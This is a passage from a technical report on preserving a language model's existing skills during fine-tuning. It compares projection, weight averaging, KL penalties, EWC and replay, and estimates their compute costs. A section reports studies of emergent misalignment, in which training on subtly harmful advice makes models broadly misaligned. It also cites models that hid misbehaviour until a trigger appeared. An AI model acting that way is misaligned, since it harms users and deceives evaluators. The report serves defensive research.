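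Scholz and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the new task's gradients. Translation training produces only small gradients on the weights behind coding or general knowledge, so a mild penalty is enough to hold them. The weights that control formality are used on every training sentence, and the gradient keeps pushing them until it overcomes the penalty. This is a hypothesis, since the researchers didn't measure how far individual weights moved. If it is right, the company should worry most about behaviour on mathematics prompts, such as explaining a solution in French when a user asks for it.

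Scholz and colleagues applied the selective pull in the last row to whole weight matrices. It preserved more of this behaviour than any other method that didn't use examples of it in training, but they don't know why. One possible reason is that the pull responds to the current gradient, while EWC fixes each weight's importance before training starts.

### Projecting updates away from protected directions

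A penalty makes some changes expensive, but a strong enough gradient can still force them through. Projection rules them out. If the columns of a matrix Q are protected directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, then

P = I − QQᵀ

removes the part of any vector that lies along them. A layer with the update ΔW = MP can learn any matrix M, but for an input x that lies entirely along the protected directions, Px is zero and the layer's output doesn't change.

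Real inputs are only partly protected. If the protected directions account for 90 per cent of an input's squared length, the remaining component is √0.1 ≈ 0.32 times as long as the input, and M can act on all of it.

Developers also have to decide where to apply the projection. Older methods project each gradient, but an optimiser such as Adam then rescales every entry separately, which can undo the projection. For example, if the protected direction is (1, 1), a projected gradient might be (1, −1). Halving its first entry gives (0.5, −1), which has a component in the protected direction. Building P into the layer avoids this because the restriction then holds for every possible M.

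The more important choice is which directions to protect. One approach uses singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a size (its singular value). It then protects the directions of the largest pieces. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports this approach by linking forgetting to rotation of these directions. Another approach takes the directions from the activations that a particular skill produces.

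Zhou and Xie (2026), in *Fora*, compared the two approaches in Qwen3-1.7B. They first trained the model on 5,000 translation examples, so that it had a clear skill to protect, and used the result as the reference. Their method then works as follows:

1. Run 500 to 1,000 translation prompts through the reference and record the vectors entering each layer. The prompts don't need answers.
2. Find the 16 directions in which these vectors are largest on average, and use them as the columns of Q.
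3. Train M on the new task, with ΔW = P_U M P_Q. Here P_Q = I − QQᵀ, and P_U stops the update from writing to the 100 leading output directions of the original weights.

The full method, Fora, adds a small term that rescales the smaller singular values of the original weights. This lets the model adjust its response to protected inputs in a limited way.

The new task was COGS, in which the model produces the logical structure of English sentences. In a second experiment it was school mathematics, and in a third Zhou and Xie protected mathematics while the model learned translation. They measured damage to translation by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. In the table, output matching is a penalty on the model for departing from the reference's predictions on the new task's inputs. The figures are averages over five random seeds.

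| Training | COGS score (%) | Translation perplexity after COGS | Translation perplexity after mathematics | Mathematics score after translation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | 4.35 | 4.35 | 49.70 |
| No protection | 99.00 | 4.74 | 4.40 | 47.43 |
| L2-SP | 98.48 | 4.75 | 4.40 | 47.13 |
| EWC | 98.84 | 4.77 | 4.40 | 47.26 |
| Projection from the weights | 98.92 | 4.86 | 4.42 | 47.05 |
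| Output matching | 92.12 | 4.39 | 4.34 | 48.28 |
| Projection from activations | 98.64 | 4.39 | 4.35 | 48.84 |
| Fora | 98.68 | 4.39 | 4.35 | 48.84 |

On COGS, only the two activation-based methods combined good retention with good learning. Output matching protected translation equally well but lost about 7 points on the new task. Perplexity varied by about 0.2 across seeds, which is large compared with the differences between methods, but Fora beat unprotected training on all five seeds. Projection from the weights blocked 100 input directions but did worse than projection from activations, which blocked 16, so the choice of directions evidently matters more than their number.

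Protecting mathematics slightly reduced how well the model learned to translate. Its score on chrF, which measures overlap with a human translation, was 0.390 with Fora and 0.396 without protection.

The damage that Fora prevented was small. Without protection, perplexity rose by the equivalent of 0.086 nats per token after COGS, and chrF fell from 0.413 to 0.405. Zhou and Xie were also testing their own method on one small model, and each run tested only the one skill it protected. A company that protected translation in this way would not find out whether refusal had changed.

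The comparison is probably unfair to EWC and L2-SP. When the model learned translation, both gave the same translation perplexity as unprotected training, to two decimal places, for every seed. This suggests the penalties were too weak to affect training much. The runs were also short. One pass through the 1,000 examples, at 64 per update, takes about 16 updates, and the best checkpoint in this experiment came after a single pass. Scholz and colleagues tried several strengths of EWC and found a large benefit.

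It's also unclear how specific the protected directions are to one skill. Protecting 4 directions preserved mathematics about as well as protecting 64. Zhou and Xie compute the directions without first subtracting the average activation, so the leading ones may be common to almost any text. They plan a control with random directions, but directions from an unrelated skill would be a better test. If those protected translation equally well, the method would be simpler to use, but the explanation of why it works would be wrong.

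A developer could reasonably leave out Fora's extra term, because it made almost no difference in the table and it weakens the guarantee. In a separate experiment, Zhou and Xie trained only that term on a different set of mathematics problems, and the original mathematics score fell from 49.7 to 23.7 per cent.

The projection also works with LoRA if the product BA replaces M. After training on COGS, translation perplexity was 4.54 with ordinary rank-16 LoRA and 4.38 with projected LoRA, while the COGS score fell by about a point. CorDA, which uses activations only to choose LoRA's starting matrices, also reached 4.38.

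### Averaging with the starting weights

Averaging can repair a model after training has finished. With θ₁ as the trained weights, the developer computes

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

and chooses α by testing several values between 0 and 1. WiSE-FT popularised this for image models in 2022. WARP (2024) brought it to RL, where it merges several separately trained policies, moves the result part of the way back to the starting model, and begins the next round from there.

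Averaging can cut KL from the reference by a larger fraction than it cuts the improvement on the new task. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the distance from the reference, so α = 0.5 leaves a quarter of the KL at θ₁. If the new task's loss is quadratic with its minimum at θ₁, the same average keeps three quarters of the improvement. At α = 0.8, the model keeps 96 per cent of the improvement and 64 per cent of the KL.

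Averaging weights sometimes improves scores on both the training task and held-out data. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) averaged the weights of an image model trained to recognise birds with its weights before that training. At α = 0.5, the score rose from 71.6 to 82.3 on a held-out set of birds and from 91.1 to 91.5 on the training task. This result comes from one model and one random seed.

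Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, tested averaging on language models. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each and tested nine other abilities. In the worst case, a Qwen model trained on medical questions fell from 93.0 to 1.1 per cent on school mathematics. But fine-tuning improved these abilities more often than it harmed them, so returning the model to the reference would also undo those improvements.

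Averaging repaired 76 per cent of the damage and kept 97.5 per cent of the new task's score, but only 56 per cent of the incidental gains. Abro and Tahir's method repaired 81 per cent of the damage and kept 73 per cent of the gains, with almost the same score on the new task. It applies singular value decomposition to the weight change, θ₁ − θ₀, and deletes the components whose singular values fall below a cut-off, which they regard as noise from training. For a square matrix, the cut-off is about 2.86 times the median singular value. Averaging was still slightly better at repairing most of the larger losses, and it did better in more of the Llama comparisons.

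The filter also restored most of the refusals that Qwen lost when trained on a common-sense task. Training lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests from 96 to 81 per cent, and filtering raised it to 94.5. Medical training, however, raised the rate from 95 to 99.5 per cent, and filtering lowered it to 91.5. Abro and Tahir didn't run these tests on averaged models. They acknowledge that the filter can delete useful learning when that learning consists of many small pieces, as it appeared to in the weight changes for Dennis and colleagues' flowcharts.

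**Averaging during training.** If training moves a model too far from the original, no average of the two may be good at both the old and new tasks. In *ORBIT*, Verma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma3-1B to recommend products by predicting codes for the next item a customer would choose. The model lost essentially all its language abilities within the first 2,000 of 50,000 steps. When they averaged the finished model with the original, no mixing weight α they tried gave both good recommendations and good language scores.

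ORBIT therefore averages while the model is still training. After each update, it measures the distance from the starting weights, θ₀. If the distance exceeds a limit, ε, it replaces the current weights with the midpoint between them and θ₀, which halves the distance, and training continues from there. An earlier method, Soup-to-Go (2025), takes the same midpoint at fixed intervals.

Averaging at fixed intervals also limits the distance. If the weights move at most s between averages, the distance settles at no more than s just after an average and 2s just before the next. This limit depends on the learning rate and the interval, whereas with ORBIT the developer sets it directly. Resetting the reference in a KL penalty does not limit the distance.

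Verma and colleagues chose to monitor distance because, among checkpoints from one Soup-to-Go run, those further from the start had lower language scores. But a correlation within one run doesn't make distance a reliable guide elsewhere, and it was a weak guide in the earlier comparisons. They report that ORBIT balanced recommendations and language better than Soup-to-Go or an L2-SP penalty. Unlike EWC, ORBIT also needs no examples of the old behaviour. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* concludes that merging models doesn't reliably reduce forgetting in common training pipelines.

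### When the smallest change is the wrong one

Emergent misalignment gives a reason to doubt the assumption behind both L2-SP and averaging that a model closer to its starting weights is safer. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) summarise work by Soligo and colleagues (2026) on models that learn from bad advice in one field. According to this summary, becoming misaligned in general takes a smaller weight change than becoming misaligned only in that field, and the general solution is also more stable.

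Suppose one weight, g, makes a model harmful on all questions, and another, n, makes it harmful only on medical questions. Fitting a set of bad medical advice requires 2g + n = 2.

| Solution | g | n | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow only | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| General only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Smallest change | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A squared-distance penalty is smallest for the last of the solutions that fit the data, which is mostly general misalignment. Averaging doesn't help either, because it shrinks g and n by the same factor. EWC could favour the narrow solution if g had a much higher Fisher information than n. With values of 100 for g and 1 for n, for example, it would give g = 0.04 and n = 1.92. But the Fisher information can be tiny for behaviour that is nearly certain in the reference, such as not giving harmful answers to ordinary questions, and EWC would then barely penalise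 changes in g.

Other evidence fits this account. Drake and Eberstadt's fully fine-tuned model moved further than their rank-1 model but was less malicious. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules in search of a narrower solution, but found no strong run that was better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss. But the effect may be less stable than these results suggest. Rao and colleagues found that a few good examples seemed to cure it almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Once they matched the lengths, models could switch repeatedly between aligned and misaligned states.

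A KL penalty can discourage the general solution because it penalises changes in outputs instead of distance in weights. Soligo and colleagues used one to suppress general misalignment, but Kaczér and colleagues report that the misalignment returned after minimal training without the penalty. The example above suggests why. The gradient for fitting the bad advice points along (2, 1), so without the penalty, each further step moves g twice as far as n, even if the model starts from the narrow solution.

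Kaczér and colleagues ran their own tests by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on four sets of subtly harmful answers. They computed the KL penalty on the training examples, with a coefficient of 0.1. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from one run per setting.

| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Same field, no penalty | Same field, KL penalty |
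|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty cut general misalignment by at least 90 per cent, but it also cut what the model learned from the data by between 31 and 62 per cent. A penalty on the distance between activations had almost no effect on either. This is further evidence that keeping a model close to the reference by an internal measure isn't enough.

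The KL penalty can also hurt performance on harmless tasks. When Kaczér and colleagues swapped the meanings of the arithmetic operators, ordinary fine-tuning scored 30 per cent on the simplest version and training with the penalty scored zero, because the reference almost never gives the newly correct answers. On questions in Faroese, which the original model couldn't answer at all, the penalty did no harm. The score was 44.6 per cent with it and 41.6 per cent without.

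A developer who relies on a KL penalty to prevent general misalignment should keep the penalty on during any later training on the same data, and repeat the open-ended questions after every later stage that runs without it.

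## What each constraint costs in computation and memory

A developer who uses a KL penalty in every stage of training must also run the reference model in every stage. Other constraints need extra copies of the weights, extra passes through a model, or extra training runs. The estimates here are for a model with 7 billion weights trained with Adam. It has 32 layers, each with four attention matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 and three MLP matrices of 4,096 by 11,008. A gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes.

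### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model

Full training usually stores five numbers for each weight:

| Stored number | Bytes per weight | Total (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 | 14 |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 14 |
| Master copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 | 28 |
| Adam's running average of the gradient | 4 | 28 |
| Adam's running average of the squared gradient | 4 | 28 |
| Total | 16 | 112 |

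A frozen reference needs only its 16-bit weights in memory, so adding a KL penalty raises total memory from 112 to 126 GB. Both totals require at least two 80 GB GPUs, so the reference may not require extra hardware.

At rank 16, LoRA adds 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) weights to each attention matrix and 16 × (4,096 + 11,008) to each MLP matrix, or 1.25 million per layer and 40 million in all. At 16 bytes each, the added weights take 0.64 GB. The frozen model takes another 14 GB, for a total of 14.6 GB. Raising the rank to 128 would increase the total to only 19.1 GB. Li and colleagues report that individual users can fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on a single 24 GB consumer GPU.

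The 16-byte figure is a rule of thumb. *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives 64 GB for full training of an 8-billion-parameter model, or 8 bytes per weight, and 18 GB for LoRA at rank 64. Training would need 8 bytes per weight if it kept the weights, gradients and both averages in 16 bits with no master copy, but rounding can then erase small updates.

These totals exclude the intermediate results that training stores for each token and, in RL, the memory for generating responses. During generation, this model stores two vectors per layer for every token, which takes about 0.5 MB per token. Generating 64 responses of 4,000 tokens at once would take 134 GB, far more than the reference model takes, although many newer models reduce this memory several-fold.

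### What the reference pass adds to each step

A KL penalty needs one forward pass of the reference for each sampled response, to compute the probabilities of the response's tokens. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight per token, and updating the policy takes about six because it includes a backward pass. If the software also recomputes the policy's own probabilities before the update, a step without the penalty takes about ten operations per weight per token, including generation. The reference adds two more, so the penalty increases the computation per step by about 20 per cent.

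The extra time is usually much shorter than an operation count suggests. The policy writes one token at a time, and *SortedRL* (2026) explains that the speed depends mainly on how fast the GPU can read the weights and stored vectors from memory. Suppose a GPU reads 3 trillion bytes and performs 400 trillion operations per second. Reading 14 GB of weights for each token of a 5,000-token response takes 23 seconds in total. The reference processes all the tokens of the finished response together, which takes about 0.2 seconds. Generating many responses at once narrows the gap, because they share each reading of the weights.

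A few long responses can also hold up the whole batch. In one step of a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct run from *EfficientRollout* (2026), 99 per cent of responses finished within 30 seconds, but the last took about 123 seconds. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) found that generation took 49 per cent of step time on ordinary tasks and 58 per cent on tasks with longer reasoning. They cite earlier studies in which it took between 70 and over 90 per cent. The reference pass matters less to the total step time when generation takes a larger share of it.

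Three papers give timings for a frozen model's forward pass. *SPEC-RL* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, then sped up generation by reusing parts of earlier responses. *DistFlow* (2025) compared its own training software with verl, a widely used library, on the same task. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) trained on logged responses, so it didn't need to generate any.

| Training | Whole step (s) | Generation (s) | Frozen model's pass (s) | Share of step |
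|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary generation | 1,266 | 768 | 67 | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reused responses | 841 | 382 | 62 | 7% |
| DistFlow | 92 | 29 | 6.5 | 7% |
| verl, same task as DistFlow | 192 | 42 | 33 | 17% |
| Logged responses | 110 | 0 | 24 | 22% |

The figure in the first row is close to the 5 to 11 per cent that Rottman and colleagues saved by dropping the penalty. Verl's pass was slow because sending data to the GPUs took 25 of the 33 seconds, so a developer with a slow KL penalty could start by checking the software. The last row is a guide to SFT, where the operation count predicts that the reference takes a quarter of the total, since it needs two operations and the update needs six.

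When generation is faster, the penalty takes up a larger share of each training step. In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026) used a small model to draft tokens for an 8-billion-parameter policy to check, which cut the step from 185 to 137 seconds. They did not time a reference model, but recomputing the policy's own probabilities took 18 seconds in both cases. A reference pass of the same length would have added 10 per cent to the slower step and 13 per cent to the faster one.

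In asynchronous training, the penalty may add no waiting time, because the reference pass can run while the training GPUs would otherwise be idle. For one asynchronous method in *Replay, Don't Resample*, generation on other GPUs took 336 of the 353 seconds in each step.

The pass through the reference model takes the same amount of computation whatever the value of β. In the *SPEC-RL* runs, β was only 0.0001, and the pass still took 67 seconds per step. Running the reference only every 20 steps, to monitor drift without a penalty, would average about 3 seconds per step.

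### Avoiding a second model

With LoRA, the policy already contains the reference weights W₀. The software computes W₀x + (α/r)BAx for the policy and only W₀x for the reference, so the KL penalty doesn't need an extra 14 GB to store the reference, though it still needs the reference's forward pass.

This works only if the reference is the model that the adapter started from. If the company trains an SFT adapter first and wants the SFT model as its reference, it can store that adapter separately, which takes 80 MB in 16-bit numbers, compared with 14 GB for a full copy. Storing 20 checkpoints takes 1.6 GB as adapters and 280 GB as full models.

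Some developers also compress the frozen weights to 4 bits each, which would reduce their memory use from 14 GB to 3.5 GB. Switching off the adapter then gives the compressed model, which may behave slightly differently from the original, so the company should run its refusal and translation tests on both.

**Storing probabilities in advance.** In SFT, the training examples are fixed, so the reference gives the same probabilities every time. The developer can run it once, save the results and remove it from the GPU. For 10 million tokens, the pass would take about six minutes on the GPU assumed above. The file size depends on what the penalty compares:

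- The correct token's probability alone takes 4 bytes per token, or 40 MB.
- The full distribution over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens takes 64,000 bytes per token, or 640 GB.
- The 50 most likely tokens and their probabilities take 200 bytes per token, or 2 GB.

The last option suits forward KL but not reverse KL, which depends heavily on tokens that the reference rarely produces. Every later run on the same data can also reuse a saved file, including runs that test other penalty strengths.

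RL generates new responses at every step, so the company can't save the reference model's probabilities for them in advance. But it could run the reference model once on a fixed set of refusal and translation prompts, save the answers and their probabilities, and then train on mathematics with a forward KL penalty on those answers. Each step would need an extra forward and backward pass of the policy on some of the saved answers, but training wouldn't need to load the reference model.

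### The other constraints

**Reward models.** *Jet-RL* (2026) notes that a reward model needs one forward pass over each response, so each extra member of an ensemble adds a pass as well as its own weights. Going from one reward model to five, each the size of the policy, adds 56 GB and four passes per response. If each pass took as long as the reference model's did in the first Qwen3-8B run, the step would be 21 per cent longer. With reward models of a billion weights each, the same change would add only 8 GB.

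The developer also has to train the extra members. Training one on 100 million tokens of comparisons takes little computation, but pretraining it separately on 2 trillion tokens would take 20,000 times as much. Separate pretraining gave Eisenstein and colleagues their best results, but few developers could devote that much computation to extra members.

The bounded reward costs much less. It needs one scored reference response per prompt, which the developer can prepare before training.

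**Gradient regularisation** needs a second gradient, which takes another forward and backward pass but no new generation. Ackermann and colleagues report that this lengthened the policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generation took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step grew by only about 1 per cent. The percentage would be much larger where the update takes up more of the step. In the first Qwen3-8B run, the update took 264 seconds, and the same 2.5-fold slowdown would lengthen the step by 31 per cent.

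The software must also keep the first gradient while it computes the second, which takes another 14 GB in 16-bit numbers. It can then restore the weights from the master copy. Also dropping the KL penalty frees the 14 GB that the reference would have used.

**LoRA.** Besides saving memory, LoRA should reduce the computation in an update by about a third. Two of the six operations per weight calculate the weight's own gradient, which frozen weights don't need. The adapter's weights add less than 1 per cent. He and colleagues nevertheless state that LoRA increases computation, most noticeably on a single GPU. Many small matrix products can use a GPU inefficiently, so a step with fewer operations may not be faster. They add that LoRA can speed up training across several GPUs because the machines exchange less data.

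**Distance penalties.** L2-SP and averaging during training both need the starting weights, which take up another 14 GB of memory. The additional time is negligible, because the penalty takes a few operations per weight for each update, while training on a million tokens takes six million operations per weight. With LoRA, the starting weights are already in memory, and the software can calculate the size of the change directly from the matrices A and B.

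EWC also stores a Fisher value for every weight. These values take 28 GB as 32-bit numbers, so EWC adds 42 GB in total, three times as much as a KL penalty. Combining EWC with LoRA would remove the second copy of the starting weights but not the Fisher values, which would then use more memory than everything else in the memory budget combined.

Estimating the Fisher information from 10,000 examples of 500 tokens requires a forward and backward pass over 5 million tokens. This would take about nine minutes at full speed on the GPU assumed above, but it takes longer in practice because the estimate requires a separate gradient for each example.

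**Projection.** Projection requires collecting activations, which takes only forward passes. A thousand prompts of 500 tokens each would take less than 20 seconds, plus the time to find the main directions in each layer. With 16 protected input directions and 100 output directions per matrix, as in Zhou and Xie's method, the stored directions take about 0.3 GB. Training with a low-rank update keeps total memory near 15 GB, but training a full matrix M alongside the frozen weights needs 126 GB.

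**Averaging after training** needs only the two sets of weights, which the software can combine one matrix at a time on an ordinary computer. Most of the computation goes into evaluating each value of α. Testing nine values on 5,000 prompts each, with 1,000-token answers, requires generating 45 million tokens. The first Qwen3-8B run generated 1,033 million tokens in training, so the search would add about 4 per cent to that total.

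### The cost of tuning

For most of the other methods, testing a new strength means training the model again. The first Qwen3-8B run took 31.7 hours, including 1.7 hours for the reference passes. Trying four values of β in full runs adds three runs, which take 95 hours, more than 50 times as long as the reference passes in one run. A method that adds no computation to each step can therefore use more computation overall than a KL penalty if its strength is harder to choose.

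The number of runs multiplies when settings interact, because they have to be tuned together. Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best strength of each method at each model size and also tried three learning rates. The gradient penalty worked best at a higher learning rate than the other methods. Testing four strengths at three learning rates takes 12 runs, and repeating the best setting with two more random seeds brings the total to 14.

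Developers can save money by tuning a constraint's strength on a smaller model or stopping unpromising runs early, but either shortcut can lead them to choose the wrong strength. The best strength may change with model size, and a short run may end before the model has drifted far enough to show that a constraint is too weak. A reasonable compromise is to rule out poor settings with short runs, then train the best two or three in full.

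The table gives the cost of each method relative to unconstrained full training at 112 GB. "Settings" lists only what the method adds.

| Method | Memory | Time per step | One-off work | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, full training | +14 GB | One reference pass: often 5–7% of an RL step, about a quarter of an SFT step | None | β |
| KL penalty with LoRA | −97 GB | LoRA's time plus one reference pass | None | β and LoRA's settings |
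| KL penalty, stored probabilities | 40 MB to 640 GB on disk | Almost none | One reference pass over the data | β |
| Five reward models instead of one | +56 GB at the policy's size | Four more forward passes | Training four more reward models | Rule for combining scores |
| Gradient regularisation | +14 GB | Update takes 2 to 2.5 times as long | None | γ, ε |
| LoRA, rank 16 | −97 GB | Up to a third less work per update | None | Rank, scale, choice of layers |
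| L2-SP | +14 GB | Almost none | None | λ |
| EWC | +42 GB | Almost none | A gradient for each example | λ, choice of examples |
| Projection with LoRA | −97 GB | Slightly more than LoRA | Activations from 500–1,000 prompts | Number of directions, choice of prompts |
| Averaging after training | None | None | An evaluation for each α | α |

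## Comparing and combining the constraints

Two constraints can need the same computing resources but preserve very different amounts of the reference model's behaviour. Published results often don't show which one preserves more, because each method has its own strength setting and the settings aren't on a common scale. For example, a KL penalty with β = 0.01 might barely affect training, while an L2-SP penalty with λ = 0.01 might almost stop it.

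### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose the company tries two methods at three strengths each, and records the mathematics score and the average of its translation and refusal scores. These numbers are invented:

| Strength | Method A, mathematics | Method A, old skills | Method B, mathematics | Method B, old skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80 | 60 | 84 | 58 |
| Medium | 75 | 67 | 80 | 66 |
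| Strong | 70 | 72 | 75 | 71 |

Method A keeps more of the old skills in every row, but the models in each row learned different amounts of mathematics. At a mathematics score of 80, A keeps 60 and B keeps 66. At 75, A keeps 67 and B keeps 71. B has the higher trade-off curve, so a company that compared forgetting at a single constraint strength would choose the wrong method.

Chance can also reverse a ranking. If scores vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so A's one-point lead in the table could easily be noise. With three seeds for each method, the standard deviation of the gap between their averages falls to 1.2 points, which is small enough to confirm B's four-point lead at a mathematics score of 75.

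Each method also needs its own learning rate. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics text and found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning. But they used the same learning rate for both, and the best rate for LoRA is usually about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning.

Few papers take these precautions. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) reviewed 64 papers that introduced LoRA variants and other ways of training a small number of weights. Only nine documented repeated runs of both the new method and its main rival, and only seven documented choosing each method's learning rate from at least three values on separate validation data.

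Li and colleagues tuned six such methods separately and trained each with three seeds. Llama-3.1-8B trained to code with LoRA scored 37.0 and 54.8 on two programming tests, and with a LoRA variant called PiSSA it scored 40.5 and 53.9. Its loss on general text rose four times as much with PiSSA as with LoRA. Choosing settings by the new-task score alone can hide this kind of difference. In one mathematics comparison, choosing them this way led to a high learning rate for LoRA, which then caused more forgetting than the other five methods.

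The tests of old behaviour must also cover subjects outside the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* introduces a benchmark of 3,202 prompts for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination. It leaves out prompts from the training subject and compares most models with a control trained on good answers to the same questions. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had become worse. The paper also cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which some defences only hid the problem, so the models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain triggers.

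### Weight averaging against other methods

In an early broad comparison, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) found weight averaging hard to beat. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* studied the skills a model loses when it learns from human preferences. They used OpenLLaMA-3B partly because its pretraining data is public, which let them test replay.

In each of ten rounds, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, then trained on the answer to each prompt that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation steadily declined. Common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

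They then retrained the starting model on the chosen answers under different constraints. They tried five strengths each of an L1 penalty (on the absolute size of weight changes) and an L2 penalty, several LoRA ranks, and three strengths of a penalty for departing from the starting model's outputs. They also tested four earlier checkpoints from the original run, and averaged the trained weights with the starting weights in different proportions. Every method reduced forgetting but also lowered reward somewhat, and averaging had a better trade-off curve than nearly all the others.

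A separate experiment used PPO with KL penalty coefficients (β) of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger β reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging again gave a much better trade-off. Values below 0.05 made training collapse, so the experiment couldn't show the effect of a weaker penalty.

The comparison favours averaging in one respect, because a single trained model provides the whole trade-off curve and each new proportion needs only an evaluation. Early stopping also needs only one run, but the penalties and LoRA need a new run for each setting. With only three to five strengths tested, some penalties may have missed their best setting. The reward model's score also served as the measure of learning, so some of the reward a constraint gave up may have had no value to users. Lin and colleagues didn't test refusal.

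Later results suggest that averaging weights takes little compute and can repair a model, but not reliably. In Abro and Tahir's experiments, it undid most of the damage while keeping almost all of the new skill. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that merging weights also improves the balance between alignment and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). But averaging failed in ORBIT, where the recommendation model had moved too far from its starting point, and *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* found no reliable benefit in common training pipelines.

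Replay looks better now than in 2023. When Lin and colleagues mixed pretraining text into the training data, replay beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation. They used up to four times as much replayed text as new text, but this was only about a thousandth of the pretraining data, so it may have contained little that exercised those skills. Later researchers got better results by choosing which examples to replay or changing how the model learns from them.

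### KL penalties and replay against emergent misalignment

Kaczér and colleagues tested both methods on emergent misalignment. As described earlier, a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 cut the share of misaligned answers to general questions from 25.3 to 2.2 per cent after training on bad legal advice. They also tried mixing in ordinary, helpful answers from a public dataset, and developed a way to choose the most useful ones:

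1. Fine-tune several models on other sets of harmful answers, so that they become misaligned.
2. Measure the average loss per token, L, on each candidate answer, under these models and under the original aligned model.
3. Rank the candidates by (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε), where the small constant ε prevents answers with tiny losses from dominating the ranking.
4. Remove refusals, which rank highly but make the trained model's answers less coherent, and mix the top candidates into the training data.

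An answer with a loss of 1.0 under the aligned model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones scores about 0.5. The misaligned models assign such an answer a lower probability than the aligned model does, so training on it works against the general misalignment.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on the bad legal advice. The last column, misaligned answers to legal questions, measures how well the model learned the training data, so a good method keeps it high and the other two columns low.

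| Training | General questions, misaligned (%) | General questions, incoherent (%) | Legal questions, misaligned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.3 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| KL penalty, 0.01 | 23.5 | 10.3 | 22.1 |
| KL penalty, 0.03 | 18.4 | 5.3 | 19.6 |
| KL penalty, 0.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 9.2 |
| KL penalty, 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Selected replay, 1% extra data | 12.6 | 14.0 | 21.5 |
| Selected replay, 5% | 0.8 | 15.0 | 21.7 |
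| Selected replay, 50% | 0.2 | 16.2 | 22.5 |

When models trained with replay and with the KL penalty learn the legal data about equally well, replay limits misalignment in general answers far better. With about 22 per cent of legal answers misaligned, 23.5 per cent of general answers are misaligned under the KL penalty, compared with 0.8 per cent under 5 per cent selected replay. The KL penalty does better on coherence.

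Most of these figures come from single runs. The paper gives both 2.2 and 3.0 per cent for the KL penalty at 0.1 on legal data, so a difference of less than a percentage point means little. The gap between the two curves is much larger.

Selecting the examples mattered less in a larger model. After the legal training with 5 per cent extra data, 4.0 per cent of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's general answers were misaligned with selected examples and 3.2 per cent with random ones. Selected examples did better than random ones on medical advice and code, and on all four datasets when the extra data rose to 50 per cent. A developer could therefore start with random examples and select them only if random ones don't work well enough.

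**Learning harmless tasks.** Replay also let models learn redefined arithmetic operators, which the KL penalty prevented. On three versions of that task, models scored between 32 and 39 per cent with selected replay, between 30 and 38 per cent without a defence, and at most 1 per cent with the penalty. Kaczér and colleagues tested the penalty only at a coefficient of 0.1 on this task, and a weaker one might have allowed some learning. Neither defence reduced performance much on the Faroese questions.

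A small RL experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on school mathematics and averaged the results over three seeds. Accuracy rose from 66.3 per cent before training to 90.7 per cent after training without a penalty. With a penalty, it was 87.7 per cent at a coefficient β of 0.1, 78.3 per cent at 0.3 and 61.3 per cent at 1.0. Replay, which alternates RL batches with batches of ordinary answers, did not reduce accuracy compared with training without a penalty. Accuracy was 91.3 per cent with 5 per cent replay and 93.7 per cent with 20 per cent. The company with the mathematics assistant could also use replay, with refusals and translations in the extra batches.

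Kaczér and colleagues used LoRA at rank 32 in every supervised run, so a low rank alone did not prevent the misalignment. They didn't train all the weights for comparison, so their experiments can't show whether LoRA made it better or worse.

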